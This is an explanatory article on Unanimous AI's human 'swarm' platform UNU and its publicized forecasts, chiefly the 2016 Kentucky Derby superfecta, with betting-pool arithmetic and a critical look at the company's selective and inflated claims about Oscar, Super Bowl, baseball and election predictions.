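# Unanimous AI's 2016 Kentucky Derby superfecta and its other publicized predictions

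## Unanimous AI and how its groups made predictions

Unanimous AI is a San Francisco technology company whose software lets groups of people answer questions together online in real time. It became widely known in May 2016, when volunteers on its platform, UNU, correctly predicted the first four finishers of the Kentucky Derby in order. By then the company's groups had forecast the Oscars, the Super Bowl and several other championships.

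Louis Rosenberg, an engineer with a Stanford doctorate who had earlier started the virtual reality company Immersion, founded Unanimous AI in 2014. In *Human Swarming and the future of Collective Intelligence*, Rosenberg (2015) wrote that the question behind the company was whether humans can swarm. Birds, fish and bees coordinate through signals that pass constantly among them. People have no such channel, but Rosenberg thought software could supply one, modeled on honeybees. Rosenberg (2016) explains in a short paper for a leading AI conference that when a colony needs a new home, scout bees search some 30 square miles, find dozens of candidate sites and "dance" for the ones they favor until enough of them back a single site. He cites the biologist Thomas Seeley's finding that colonies make the best choice more than 80 percent of the time.

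The company uses the word "swarm" for a group of people who answer a question together in real time on its platform, and "Swarm AI" for the technology that combines their live inputs into one answer. The platform first appeared as UNUM in the conference paper *Human Swarms, a real-time method for collective intelligence* (2015).

One of the two purposes of the public predictions was testing. A championship has a fixed date and an undisputed result, so anyone can score a forecast of it. Unanimous AI's press release *Swarm A.I. Correctly Predicts the Kentucky Derby, Accurately Picking all Four Horses* (2016) describes the forecasts as a regular check on whether many minds do better than one. Rosenberg similarly told the racing journalist Bill Finley that he was neither a sports fan nor a gambler, but that sport made a good test tube (Finley, 2017).

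The other purpose was publicity. Rosenberg had been pitching the idea in guest articles, according to The Next Web's *Unanimous A.I. treats humans like bees to make better decisions* (2016). The company's posts about its forecasts also tended to end with an invitation to join. Publicity favors successful forecasts, which conflicts with the aim of testing, because a test has to count every forecast. Unanimous AI's blog post *3 Kinds of Artificial Intelligence, One Simple Question* (December 2015) lists five past successes and no failures.

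### One question, step by step

The company recruited people for its sessions by emailing its users about coming topics, and sometimes asked for people with particular experience. Furness reports in *"Swarm Intelligence" Correctly Predicted a Superfecta* that it wanted only people who had lived in or visited Austin for a session about the SXSW festival.

The members log in to a central server at the same time. A question appears on every screen, with the possible answers in a ring around the edge. In one of Rosenberg's examples, 90 people chose from six answers to the question of what Congress's top priority should be. After a countdown, a puck appears in the middle. Each member controls a graphical magnet with a mouse or a finger, and its position sets the direction and strength of that member's pull. The closer the magnet is to the puck, the harder it pulls, so members with mixed feelings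 can hold back. Everyone sees the puck move as they pull on it together, and the group has 60 seconds to bring it to an answer.

The software treats the puck as a physical object with mass, damping and friction. Five times a second, it adds up the members' pulls as vectors and moves the puck in response. The mass keeps a single sudden tug from throwing the puck across the screen, and the damping and friction bring it to rest when the pulls cancel out. Because the puck keeps moving, members have to keep moving their magnets to stay close to it.

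Rosenberg stresses that a pull towards one answer also works against the others, much as bees both promote a site and obstruct its rivals. How far this holds depends on the layout. If six answers are spaced evenly around a circle, with the puck at the center, and one member pulls towards answer A with a force of 1, the component of that force towards any other answer is the cosine of the angle between the two. This is −1 for the answer opposite A, −0.5 for the two beside that one, and +0.5 for A's immediate neighbors. Supporters of adjacent answers therefore help each other at the start and become rivals only as the puck nears the edge. The 2016 paper does not discuss this, but it means the placement of the answers could affect a close result.

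Members can change sides at any moment, and the method relies on their doing so. For example, a member who likes answer C and dislikes A might see the puck drifting between A and B, realize that C has lost, and switch to B to block A. Rosenberg told Finley that the puck moves in the direction the group can best agree on, and that "it is not always the most popular choice." The Next Web's reporter, who joined a session of 50 people, thought it felt a lot like using a Ouija board.

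In 2015 a group of 52 took 22 seconds to settle on a likely Republican presidential nominee. But if opinion splits in opposite directions, the puck hangs in the middle. UNU gave each answer a "brainpower" score, from 100 percent for a quick decision down to 0 for a group that stayed stuck. The name is misleading because the score measures how readily people agreed, which has no direct connection with whether they were right. Furness also points out that a finished session doesn't show which answer came second.

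A ring of answers holds only a handful of options, but a race with ten runners has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible orders for the first four places. The company therefore split the prediction into a series of smaller questions. The group first cuts the field to a shortlist and then ranks what is left. In Finley's account, the members decide which horse on the shortlist will finish fourth, then third, then second, then first. This makes the task manageable, but a horse dropped in the first round cannot come back unless the organizers reopen the question, and no one judges the complete order as a whole.

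### Whether this is artificial intelligence

The software runs the server, shows everyone the same puck, adds up the pulls and keeps time, while the participants supply all the knowledge of the subject. Even Chicago Innovation's admiring description, *Unanimous A.I*, says that Swarm AI has no database to learn from and takes the participants' knowledge, intuition and values as its input.

Rosenberg defends the label "AI" by noting that researchers have long copied the brain by building neural networks, and that they already use the term "swarm intelligence" for groups of robots or simulated agents. He likens a bee colony to a brain because in both, many simple units weigh noisy evidence at once, excite and inhibit one another, and converge on a decision. If people linked in the same way reach better answers than any of them could alone, he argues, the extra intelligence belongs to the system,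 which is artificial. Rosenberg calls this a "human-in-the-loop" approach and has argued that it is a safer kind of AI because human values stay inside it. On the podcast Voices in AI, he said the company uses AI algorithms to connect people instead of replacing them.

Before the Derby, others had doubted that the method was AI. In January 2016, the Lifeboat Foundation's blog post *How ‘artificial swarm intelligence’ uses people to make better predictions than experts* (2016) called it "not true AI", a view the post credits to Yampolskiy, because the system only finds patterns in human input. Two commenters replied that earlier methods take a snapshot of opinion, whereas swarming creates a living system from which something new emerges. The post's author was not persuaded. A few months later, a commenter on Slashdot's *Swarm AI Correctly Predicts Kentucky Derby Superfecta, Turns $20 Into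 $11,000* suggested "collective intelligence" as a better name. Journalists sometimes used both descriptions. Morris (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, begins by describing a platform that "crowdsources the insights of experts."

The critics have the stronger argument about UNU as Rosenberg described it in 2016. The paper describes a simulated puck and a feedback loop but mentions no component that learns or holds information about the question, so the forecast depends on the people. A December 2015 post on the company's blog tends to support this. Its staff asked Apple's assistant Siri, the chatbot Cleverbot and 40 people on UNU who would win the Super Bowl. Siri returned old results, Cleverbot answered "Me", and the 40 people named a plausible team. The post presents this as a success for "a unique form of AI" but concludes that "humans are still miles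 ahead of Artificial Intelligences." Rosenberg's use of the term has some basis in research on swarms, but no program studied the horses' past races, as readers will probably imagine when they see that "AI" picked a horse.

### Polls, averages and betting markets

The company claimed more broadly that swarms beat older ways of pooling opinion. Rosenberg and Willcox (2019) write in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence* that votes, polls, surveys and prediction markets treat each participant as a "passive source of data", whereas a swarm makes each one an active member.

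Finley imagines 40 racing experts, of whom 15 like one horse, 10 a second and 8 a third. A poll would show the first horse leading, although 25 of the 40 did not choose it. On UNU, those 25 could unite behind another horse, but it is not obvious why this should make a forecast more accurate. When a group is choosing a restaurant, the answer that most people can accept is more or less by definition the right one, but a group's compromise on a horse does not affect how it runs. The argument depends on people who know more pulling harder and holding out longer, while the unsure give way. If confidence goes with knowledge, the tug-of-war gives informed people more weight than a headcount would, but it gives them less if the confident people lack that knowledge.

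When many people separately guess how many beans are in a jar, averaging their guesses tends to cancel the high ones against the low ones, provided that people make their mistakes independently. A swarm gives up that independence on purpose. Hope Reese, the technology reporter who challenged the company to forecast the Derby, explained to Burton in *Pick 4* that the method "doesn't take an average" and lets members influence each other while they decide. This influence can spread good information, but it can also spread an error if an early movement of the puck draws in undecided members. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* that they designed the company's later chat platform partly to reduce "social influence bias."

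The contrast with betting markets is the weakest of the three. *Crowds vs swarms, a comparison of intelligence* (Rosenberg, Baltaxe and Pescetelli, 2016) groups market transactions with polls and surveys, as input that people provide in isolation. But bettors at a racetrack watch the odds shift as other people's money comes in, and they can respond until betting closes. Several Slashdot readers objected on these grounds that racing odds had long been a form of swarm intelligence. A market does differ from a swarm in that it weights opinions by money, makes people lose money for being wrong, and puts a price on every horse, while a swarm returns a single answer. Still, anyone who forecasts a race is competing with the public forecast that the odds already provide.

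### How a betting pool works

American racetracks use parimutuel betting. All bets of one type go into a pool, the track withholds a share called the takeout, and the winners divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. The bettors, rather than a bookmaker, therefore set the odds through their bets.

If a five-horse race has $1,000 in its win pool and a takeout of 20 percent, the people who bet on the winning horse share the remaining $800.

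| Horse | Total staked | Return on $1 if it wins | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $2.00 | 1–1 |
| B | $250 | $3.20 | 2.2–1 |
| C | $200 | $4.00 | 3–1 |
| D | $100 | $8.00 | 7–1 |
| E | $50 | $16.00 | 15–1 |

The final odds are the odds on each horse to win when betting closes. They give the profit on each dollar bet, so a winning $1 bet on C at 3–1 returns $3 plus the original dollar. Before betting opens, the track publishes its own estimate of the final odds, called the morning line. If the morning line listed C at 5–1 but the public bet more on C than the track expected, the final odds could drop to 3–1. Everyone who backed C would then get 3–1, including those who bet early hoping for 5–1.

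The pool also serves as a forecast. Horse A attracted 40 percent of the money, so the bettors together gave it roughly a 40 percent chance of winning. Because of the takeout, a bet on A returns only $2 for each dollar, so it breaks even only if A wins half the time. If the chances implied by the pool are right for every horse, a bet on any of them loses 20 cents on the dollar in the long run. A group that always agrees with the pool can therefore pick many winners and still lose money.

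A superfecta is a bet on the first four finishers in exact order, and it has its own pool. Five horses can fill the first four places in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways. Suppose bettors put $500 into this pool, the track again takes 20 percent, and $32 of the bets are on the order A, B, C, D. If that order comes in, the people who bet on it split $400, or $12.50 for each dollar they bet.

The order A, B, C, D pays only $12.50, though a blind guess would hit it once in 120 races, because bettors put 6.4 percent of their money on it, which implies a chance of about 1 in 16. The win pool gives nearly the same figure. Horse A has 40 percent of the money. With A removed, B has 25 of the remaining 60 percent, then C has 20 of the remaining 35, and D has 10 of the last 15. If removing a horse leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged, the chance of that order is 40/100 × 25/60 × 20/35 × 10/15,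 or about 6.3 percent. The same calculation for E, D, C, B gives about 1 in 2,100, so that order is more than a hundred times less likely, even though each is one of the same 120 possible orders.

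## The 2016 Kentucky Derby prediction and the bets on it

The Kentucky Derby is a mile-and-a-quarter race for three-year-old horses at Churchill Downs in Louisville. Up to 20 horses start, which makes it much harder to forecast than an ordinary race. Races at the track's 2014 spring meeting averaged about seven starters (McGee, 2014, *All-sources handle at Churchill spring meet down sharply*).

In late April 2016, Reese challenged Unanimous AI to name the first four finishers. David Baltaxe, the company's chief information officer, recalled in its May 9 press release that the staff were reluctant because none of them knew anything about racing. They accepted anyway and found volunteers through an online ad. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence* and several other outlets reported that twenty people took part.

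### Two ten-minute sessions

In the first session, the group narrowed the field of 20 horses to four and then ranked them. About a week later, on May 4, Churchill Downs drew the post positions, the horses' places in the starting gate. The draw matters in a field this large because a horse on the inside can get boxed in and one on the outside may have to run farther. The company brought the group back for another ten minutes and asked whether it wanted to change anything. The group replaced one of its four horses with an alternate.

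The company did not name the dropped horse or its replacement in the press release or in its blog post about the race, *Swarm Intelligence Nails Kentucky Derby Superfecta, turns $20 into $11,000*. Since the final list was right in every place, the list before the swap must have contained at least one wrong horse, and a superfecta bet on the first session's picks would have lost.

Churchill Downs' *Kentucky Derby 142 Post Positions & Quotes* (2016) lists the morning line alongside the draw, so anyone who looked up the post positions for the second session could also see how the track ranked the horses. The company presents the change as a response to the draw, but the members could equally have been moving towards the track's ranking.

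On May 6, the day before the race, TechRepublic published the picks: Nyquist, Exaggerator, Gun Runner and Mohaymen. Unanimous AI described Reese's article as skeptical and said it quoted an expert who thought the method would disrupt gambling markets if it really worked.

On May 7, Danzing Candy led for most of the first mile before tiring. Nyquist took the lead in the stretch and held off Exaggerator, who had been 15th early on, by a length and a quarter. Gun Runner finished third, a head in front of Mohaymen. Mohaymen held fourth by a nose over Suddenbreakingnews, a fast-finishing 24.6–1 outsider.

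### Who bet what

A $1 bet on the winning superfecta paid $542.10, according to the official race chart posted online by Eclipse Thoroughbred Partners (2016), which co-owned one of the beaten horses. Two winning tickets got most of the attention and are easy to confuse. Reese, who was at the track, bet $1 and collected $542.10, while Unanimous AI bet $20 and collected $10,842. In a later blog post, *UNU wins again…*, the company reported a third winner, a novice named Jeff Peltier who had picked horses the year before by their jockeys' exotic names.

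| Bettor | Bet | Return at the official payout | Amount reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope Reese | $1 superfecta | $542.10 | $542.10 |
| Unanimous AI | $20 superfecta | $10,842 | $10,842 |
| Unanimous AI | $20 trifecta | $1,734 | "an additional $2,000" |
| Jeff Peltier | $50 superfecta | $27,105 | $27,000 |

Some small differences between news stories depend on whether the writer subtracted the stake. Reese told Burton that the bet earned $541, and Hale (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Wins Almost $11,000 On Horse Bets*, gives the company's winnings as $10,822.

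The company's figure of $2,000 for the trifecta, a bet on the first three finishers in order, is about 15 percent too high. The chart shows a payout of $173.40 for $2, so a $20 ticket returned $1,734. The company also claimed a total win of $12,822 on $40 of bets, but the two tickets returned $12,576, for a profit of $12,536.

These slips look more like carelessness than salesmanship, since the same blog post understates the return on investment, giving 5,400 percent when the superfecta ticket made about 54,000 percent. Furness, writing for the research firm Emerj, put Rosenberg's winnings higher, at $13,000, which Rosenberg reportedly shared among the employees. Furness also wrote that a $100 bet would have returned $540,000, but the correct figure is $54,210.

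### How unlikely the winning order was

The four horses on UNU's list were the four on which the public had bet the most to win, and they finished in the order of their final odds, as Cindy Pierson Dulay pointed out in the race report *2016 Kentucky Derby Results* (2016). One Slashdot reader gave the odds as 116,000 to 1, which would be right only if the horses had been picked at random, since twenty horses can fill the first four places in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 ways.

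| Horse | Finish | Morning line | Final odds | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyquist | 1st | 3–1 | 2.3–1 | 24.8% |
| Exaggerator | 2nd | 8–1 | 5.1–1 | 13.4% |
| Gun Runner | 3rd | 10–1 | 10.3–1 | 7.3% |
| Mohaymen | 4th | 10–1 | 11.8–1 | 6.4% |
| Mor Spirit | 10th | 12–1 | 12.8–1 | 5.9% |
| Creator | 13th | 10–1 | 16.4–1 | 4.7% |

There are two ways to estimate the chance of this order from the betting, and one uses the superfecta pool. McGee reported that Churchill Downs had raised its takeout in 2014 to 17.5 percent on bets to win and 22 percent on "exotic" bets, which include the superfecta. If the 22 percent rate still applied in 2016, the winners shared 78 cents of every dollar in the pool. Each winning dollar returned $542.10, so the share of the money bet on the winning order was 0.78 ÷ 542.10, or about 1 dollar in 695.

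The 2016 chart does not list the takeout, but the rate for win bets can be estimated from the final odds. A dollar on Nyquist at 2.3–1 returned $3.30, and 1 ÷ 3.30 is 30.3 percent. Adding up the same calculation for all 20 horses gives 122 percent, which corresponds to a takeout of 18 percent. That is half a point above the 2014 rate because tracks round payouts down to the nearest ten cents. The 2014 rate for win bets was almost certainly still in force, and the rate for exotic bets probably was too. The exotic rate barely affects the answer, since the old rate of 19 percent would give 1 in 669.

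The superfecta pool held $10,897,824, which agrees with figures in the trade press. Hegarty (2016), in *Wagering on Kentucky Derby dips as some bettors get shut out*, reported that superfecta betting fell 17.8 percent from 2015 after a popular betting website crashed 81 minutes before the start, and Daily Racing Form (2017) put the 2015 pool at $13.25 million. After the takeout, about $8.5 million remained, enough to pay $542.10 for each of roughly 15,700 winning dollars bet. If bettors had spread their money evenly over all possible orders, about $94 would have gone on each.

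Reese, the company and Peltier together bet $71 of the $15,700 placed on the winning order, less than half a percent. The company heard from other readers who had won, but most of the winning money probably came from people who had never used UNU and liked the favorites. The company joked that it was kicking itself for not betting more, but another $1,000 on the same order would have cut the payout to about $510 per dollar.

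The other estimate starts from the odds to win. Dividing each horse's figure by the total of 122 percent removes the takeout and gives the implied chances in the table. The chance of the full order then follows from the chain of fractions in the five-horse example earlier, which statisticians call Harville's formula after David Harville. Nyquist wins with a chance of 24.8 percent. The other 19 horses share the remaining 75.2 percent, of which Exaggerator has 13.4, and so on down the list:

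24.8/100 × 13.4/75.2 × 7.3/61.7 × 6.4/54.5 ≈ 0.06 percent, or about 1 in 1,600.

The formula assumes that the remaining horses keep their relative chances, which is doubtful because a strong horse that fails to win has often run into trouble and may finish well back instead of second. The calculation may therefore overstate the favorites' chances. But it also treats the odds as accurate, and bettors tend to put too much on outsiders and too little on favorites, as a Slashdot reader noted, which would make this order more likely than the formula implies.

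The gap between 1 in 695 and 1 in 1,600 may exist because many people bet the favorites in order, which is the easiest ticket to think of. A fair estimate of the chance is around 1 in 1,000, about a hundred times higher than 1 in 116,280.

The "540 to 1" in most headlines is the payout after the track had taken its share, not an estimate of the chance. To break even in the long run on such a ticket, a bettor would need the order to come in more than once in 542 races. If the chance was 1 in 695, a $1 bet was worth 78 cents on average, and if it was 1 in 1,600, about 34 cents. The group gave no probability for its list, so there is no way of knowing whether it considered the bet a good one.

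### What the group added to the odds

All these figures measure how unusual it was for the favorites to finish in order. Anyone who had bet on the favorites in that order would have won along with the group. Whether the group showed skill depends on what it knew beyond the public ranking.

There is no good reason to doubt that the prediction was genuine. TechRepublic published the picks before betting closed, so the group could not have copied the final odds. One Slashdot reader objected that a website can change an article later, but Reese and the company both held winning tickets, and Futurism's *‘Swarm Intelligence’ Predicts the Kentucky Derby’s First 4 Finishers, Wins $11000* included a photograph of the company's slip.

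The morning line, available by the second session, already had Nyquist first and Exaggerator second. Gun Runner, Mohaymen and Creator were tied for third at 10–1, so someone who followed the morning line and broke the tie at random would have had six possible lists of the top four, one of them correct. On this view, the group's own contribution was to choose the correct list from those six. The group deserves some credit for leaving out Creator, whose odds lengthened to 16.4–1 in the betting and who finished 13th. But Gun Runner beat Mohaymen by only a head, and Mohaymen took fourth by only a nose.

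The company's best evidence comes from surveys of the members' individual picks. Rosenberg stressed that "not a single individual" had all four right. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 20 people who each had a 1 in 700 chance of naming the order would all miss 97 percent of the time. The same applies to the track's experts, none of whom named the first four.

The members' most popular individual picks would have got only Nyquist right. If the 20 had merely been copying the morning line, a poll of them should have put Exaggerator second as well. The list they made together was more accurate than their separate answers and closer to the public ranking, as Rosenberg's theory predicts.

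But the company did not state when the members filled in the survey, which weakens the comparison. If they did so before the first session, they answered before the draw and the morning line, while the group made its final list after both. A fair test would compare the survey with the first session's list, which was also wrong, or repeat the survey after the draw, though either would still cover only one race.

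### The "435% amplification" and the IQ of 452

Rosenberg used the survey to calculate a score called the Amplification Intelligence Quotient, which divides the group's percentage of correct answers by its members' average. The group put 100 percent of the horses in the right places and its members averaged 23 percent, which gives a score of 4.35. The company called this "a 435% amplification of intelligence." Rosenberg then multiplied an average IQ of 104 by 4.35 and got 452 for the group.

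The arithmetic has a small error, since a score 4.35 times as high is an increase of 335 percent. More seriously, the whole calculation rests on four answers about one race. Members averaged 23 percent, or slightly less than one horse in four, which is about what they would score if nearly all of them had Nyquist first and little else right. The group could only score 0, 25, 50 or 100 percent, or 75 percent if a horse from outside its list took one of the places. If Suddenbreakingnews had finished a few inches further ahead, the group would have scored 75 percent and its IQ would have been 339. If Mohaymen had instead caught Gun Runner, the group would have scored 50 percent and its IQ would have been 226.

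Multiplying an IQ score is meaningless in any case, because the score indicates a person's rank among other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually set one standard deviation at 15 points, so 452 would be more than 23 standard deviations above the average. Rosenberg's method would also assign an IQ of 452 to everyone who bet on the four favorites in order. He limited the claim to "this context" and called it "a pretty fun way to look at it," so it was perhaps half a joke, but it appeared in a press release beside figures that the company meant seriously.

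### How news outlets reported it

The press release mentions that Nyquist was the favorite, but only to show how little the members' poll had achieved. It omits that the other three horses were next in the betting, as does most of the coverage. CBS News listed the four horses and the 540–1 payout without the horses' individual odds, and Futurism gave the payout without naming the horses. Furness, who also wrote for Emerj, left the individual odds out of a Digital Trends article, *Despite 540-to-1 odds, a swarm AI system correctly predicted the Kentucky Derby*. Hale asked whether the win was "blind luck" and then explained swarms of bees. All four articles relied on the company's account of the group's performance, and Furness and Hale quoted the press release at length.

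As the story spread, the volunteers were described as increasingly expert. The company had said they were people who answered an online ad. Futurism described them as people "who knew the event," Digital Trends described them as knowledgeable Derby fans, and by 2017 Finley was calling them "twenty handicappers," a term for people who study horses' form in order to bet. The betting trade site SBC News (2016) credited an algorithm, which it said had sent "a shockwave through the US betting industry."

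Accounts of the experts' record also changed. Furness wrote in Digital Trends that none of the Churchill Downs experts had picked the winner, but wrote in the Emerj article that one of five had. The company's blog post made the claim about a different panel, polled by the sports site SB Nation.

Slashdot readers assessed the prediction better than the reporters did. On May 10, three days after the race, several pointed out that the favorites had finished in order, which explained the low payout for a 20-horse superfecta. One guessed that about a thousand other people had won the bet. Another wondered how many AI systems had got the race wrong and received no coverage. The company had mentioned one, Microsoft's Bing Predicts, which got only Nyquist right.

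The point reached the wider press a year later, when UNU's picks for the 2017 Derby failed. According to a later summary in Slashdot's *AI-Powered 'HorseGPT' Fails to Predict This Year's Kentucky Derby Winner*, Morris observed that the 2016 race had clearer favorites, and TechRepublic suggested that it had an unusual cluster of a few top horses. The final odds support this for Nyquist and Exaggerator. Behind them, Gun Runner, Mohaymen and Mor Spirit had nearly equal odds, and Mor Spirit finished tenth.

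## The Oscars, the Super Bowl, the World Series and Time's Person of the Year

The Derby was one of several events that Unanimous AI publicly forecast in 2016. Newsweek asked the company to predict the Oscars and the Boston Globe asked it to predict the baseball season, while the company chose the Super Bowl and Time magazine's Person of the Year. Its groups also forecast the presidential election, but the company mentioned that forecast much less often afterwards.

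### The Oscars

UNU's Oscar score of 11 out of 15, which journalists often quote, is from the 2015 awards, though some journalists give the wrong year. According to Unanimous AI's *“Human Swarms” Unleash the Collective Intelligence of Online Groups* (2015), 48 people first predicted the 15 categories on their own and averaged 6 right. A group from the same pool then answered together and got 11. The company added in *A.I. and THE OSCARS* that the most popular answers would have scored 7, while the best individual and the New York Times each got 9.

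Lalwani, in *AI that picked Oscar winners could predict the next US president*, correctly described the Oscar result as the previous year's. But Digital Trends' *Will swarm intelligence predict America's next president?* (2016) dated it to February 2016 and credited it to "7 laymen". Unanimous AI later said the 2015 group had about 50 people, so its size is uncertain.

Newsweek published Unanimous AI's picks for the 2016 Oscars a few days before the ceremony. The group of 50 movie fans who made them, mostly volunteers from Reddit and similar forums, got 13 of 17 categories right, or 76 percent. In *Swarm Intelligence vs the Experts on Oscar Predictions*, the company compared this with 67 percent for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and 63 to 67 percent for five individual critics.

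The comparison is unfair to FiveThirtyEight, which forecast only the six major awards and predicted four correctly. UNU predicted three of those six. It chose *The Revenant* for Best Picture, Kate Winslet for supporting actress and Sylvester Stallone for supporting actor, but *Spotlight*, Alicia Vikander and Mark Rylance won. Most of UNU's correct picks came from the other 11 categories, where it missed only one.

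The critics' percentages cannot come from the same 17 categories either. Ten right out of 17 would be 59 percent and 11 would be 65, but 63 percent fits 15 right out of the Academy's full list of 24 awards, which includes three for short films that few people see. The company did score Variety's staff on the same 17 categories, and they got 14 right.

Picking the favorites in the major categories would also have gotten one more award right than the group did. Fortune (2016) reported that every expert on the awards site GoldDerby expected Brie Larson and Leonardo DiCaprio to win, and that most leaned towards Vikander and Stallone. A Las Vegas oddsmaker had *The Revenant* at even money and *Spotlight* at 8–5. The group's picks differed from these favorites only in leaving out Vikander, who won. DiCaprio's win, which Newsweek put in its headline, was about as safe as Oscar predictions get.

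The company has repeated the exercise in most years since, and has published these scores:

| Awards | Participants | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 or about 50 | 11 of 15 |
| 2016 | 50 | 13 of 17 |
| 2017 | 107 | 12 of 16 |
| 2018 | 40 | 15 of 16 |
| 2020 | Several groups | 14 of 16 |
| 2023 | 20 | 14 of 16 |
| 2025 | Unknown | 14 of 16 |

*Unanimous A.I. Once Again Turns Amateurs in Experts on Oscar Night* reported 89 percent accuracy for 2017, but that figure covers only the nine categories in which the group was most confident. Its one miss was Best Picture, where it chose *La La Land* and *Moonlight* won. Before the ceremony, *Artificial Intelligence Takes on the Experts on Oscar Night* (2017) had reported "very high conviction" in *La La Land*. Afterward, the company wrote that the group had shown "below average confidence" in the film. The group correctly predicted one upset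 that year, *The Salesman* for best foreign film.

The group's best Oscars result came in 2018, when it missed only Production Design. It correctly picked *The Shape of Water* for Best Picture. *AI Predicted Oscar Winners with Stunning 94% Accuracy* says most experts and the Las Vegas odds favored *Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri*. Inverse's coverage reprinted much of the company's post. The group has otherwise done poorly on Best Picture. IoT World Today's *Oscars 2022* (2022) reported that it gave *The Power of the Dog* a 48 percent chance, but *CODA* won.

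Over the seven years in the table, the groups got 93 of 112 picks right, or 83 percent. The table leaves out the company's picks for 2019, 2022 and 2024, so the full average could be different. Microsoft reported that a statistical model built by its economist David Rothschild got 19 of 24 awards right in 2013 and 21 of 24 in 2014. Those picks covered every category and were also 83 percent correct.

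Many of these awards are easy to predict by Oscar night. The Next Web (2020) called that year's four acting winners "rather obvious choices" because all four had already won at the Golden Globes and other earlier ceremonies. The Numbers' *Predicted vs. Actual Oscar Winners* (2020) shows that a vote among users of a film-data site also got all four right. UNU's groups clearly did better than their average member, but there is little evidence that they did better than someone who followed the awards season closely.

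### The Super Bowl

News stories that credit UNU with predicting "the Super Bowl" may refer to either of two different forecasts. One was made in February 2016, when a group of 28 people made picks for 20 proposition bets, which are side bets on details of a game. These ranged from the winner to the color of the Gatorade poured over the coach. The company recorded the picks on February 5, two days before Denver played Carolina, and bet $5 on each.

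One bet was refunded because the event never happened, and 13 of the other 19 won, for a profit of about $35. In *Swarm A.I. takes on the masses… and WINS*, the company reported that 469 people had predicted the same events in an online contest. They averaged 9 right out of 19, and only four beat the group.

This is a respectable result from a small test. If every bet had been a coin toss, guessing would have got at least 13 of 19 right about 8 percent of the time. The challengers entered for free, for a chance at a $500 prize, so they had less reason to think hard than people betting their own money. The company also reported a 23 percent profit from a smaller test the year before, in which the group beat all but one of 74 challengers.

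The company's account of the 2016 Super Bowl test covers side bets and does not name the team the group chose to win. Within weeks, though, eTeknix's *An AI Tries to Predict the Academy Awards Results* credited UNU with predicting "the winners of the Super Bowl".

A year later, according to Hodgkins in *Swarm AI correctly predicted the outcome of Super Bowl LI*, 40 football fans forecast how many points each team would score and arrived at the exact final score, New England 34, Atlanta 28. Newspapers in the Scripps Howard group had published 1,641 Super Bowl score predictions over 19 years, and two were exact. At that rate, an exact prediction has about a 1 in 820 chance, similar to the chance of the favorites finishing in order at the Derby.

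Predicting the exact score probably took little skill. New England trailed by 25 points, tied the game at 28 near the end and won with a touchdown in overtime. The group may have had good reasons to expect a close, high-scoring New England win, but nobody could have foreseen that sequence. The video game Madden NFL also produced the exact score when its makers simulated the 2015 Super Bowl, according to The Robot Report. The following year, it wrongly predicted that Carolina would beat Denver.

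Hodgkins wrote after the game and did not mention where the company had published the score beforehand. Unanimous AI posted its side-bet picks for the game on February 3, two days before it was played, but the score may not have been among them. For the Derby, by contrast, TechRepublic printed the whole list the day before the race.

### The World Series

The Boston Globe's challenge produced the company's most impressive forecast outside racing. A group of the paper's readers named nine of the ten teams that reached the 2016 baseball playoffs. Their other pick, the St. Louis Cardinals, missed by one game. The group also correctly predicted that the Chicago Cubs would beat Cleveland in the World Series, though it took them seven games rather than the predicted six.

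The company gave conflicting dates for its World Series predictions. Its October release, *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Predicts World Series Matchup* (2016), placed the challenge in the All-Star break, which falls in mid-July. A copy of its November 3 release on a gaming forum, titled *AI predicted Oscars Kentucky Derby And Cubs win back in July* (2016), dated the predictions to "early July", but the nearly identical version on the company's own site, *UNU Makes Yet Another Remarkable Prediction in Chicago* (2016), dated them to "early August".

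August is almost certainly right. *Baseball Swarm Nails Final 8 Playoff Teams for the Boston Globe* dates the session to August 3, and according to the company's year-end summary, the Globe published the picks in early August. The Globe probably issued the challenge in July and assembled the group a few weeks later. Teams had played about two-thirds of their games by August 3, so the group was not predicting what Rosenberg called "the full baseball season".

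The company also wrote that "few fans or pundits" had predicted a Cubs title. The Cubs had gone 108 years without one, but in 2016 they were an obvious choice and finished with the best record in baseball. Anyone who always picked the team with the best record would have picked the Cubs, although Smith Brain Trust's *Three Reasons Baseball Defies Prediction Models* (2016) found that such teams had won the World Series only 19 percent of the time since 1994, no more often than the weakest team in the playoffs.

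Naming both finalists is harder. With eight teams left, and if every series is a coin toss, the chance of naming both finalists is 1 in 16, and of also naming the champion 1 in 32. The group also had to pick those eight teams, two months earlier, so this was a good forecast, though some luck helped.

The company made at least three forecasts for the 2017 season. In the spring, *Unanimous A.I. Releases its 2017 MLB Predictions* (2017) predicted that the Cubs would beat the Boston Red Sox in the World Series, but neither team reached it. On August 23, another group correctly predicted every playoff team and both finalists, the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Houston Astros, but it favored the Dodgers, and the Astros won. In October, just before the playoffs, a group picked Cleveland to beat the New York Yankees in the first round (*Swarming MLB*, 2017), but Cleveland lost.

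Once the finalists were known, the company announced its August forecast in *Swarming MLB*, under the headline "AI Nails World Series Teams". The post mentions the 2016 success but not the two other forecasts for 2017. The August group deserves credit for picking all ten playoff teams, but forecasting the same season three times gave the company three chances at a result it could publicize.

### The 2016 presidential election

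Analytics India Magazine (2017) reported that Swarm AI had correctly predicted Donald Trump's victory over Hillary Clinton. The company's groups had in fact predicted at least three times that Clinton would become president.

On June 1, 2016, a group answered political questions for Reddit users. Its members had responded to online ads open to any American of voting age. The Daily Herald's *An A.I. hive mind answers Reddit's burning politics questions* reported that they named Clinton as the next president. TechRepublic then ran its own sessions with the company. A group that met before the debates and another of 45 people that met shortly before the vote both expected Clinton to win "by a little", according to TechRepublic (2016). The groups were wrong, as were most forecasters. FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 77.8 percent chance when the second group met.

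*UNU ponders the POLLS on Election Day* (2016) describes a group that looked at the national polls on Election Day and predicted that Clinton would win the popular vote. The researchers then told the members that polls showed a lead of 3 to 5 points and asked where in that range the result would fall. Clinton won the popular vote by about 2 points, which was below the range the members were given.

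After the election, Unanimous AI noted "for the record" that it had predicted Clinton would win the popular vote by 3.7 points. It did not mention the forecasts that she would win the presidency. The popular-vote forecast was right about the winner, but nearly every national poll also showed Clinton ahead.

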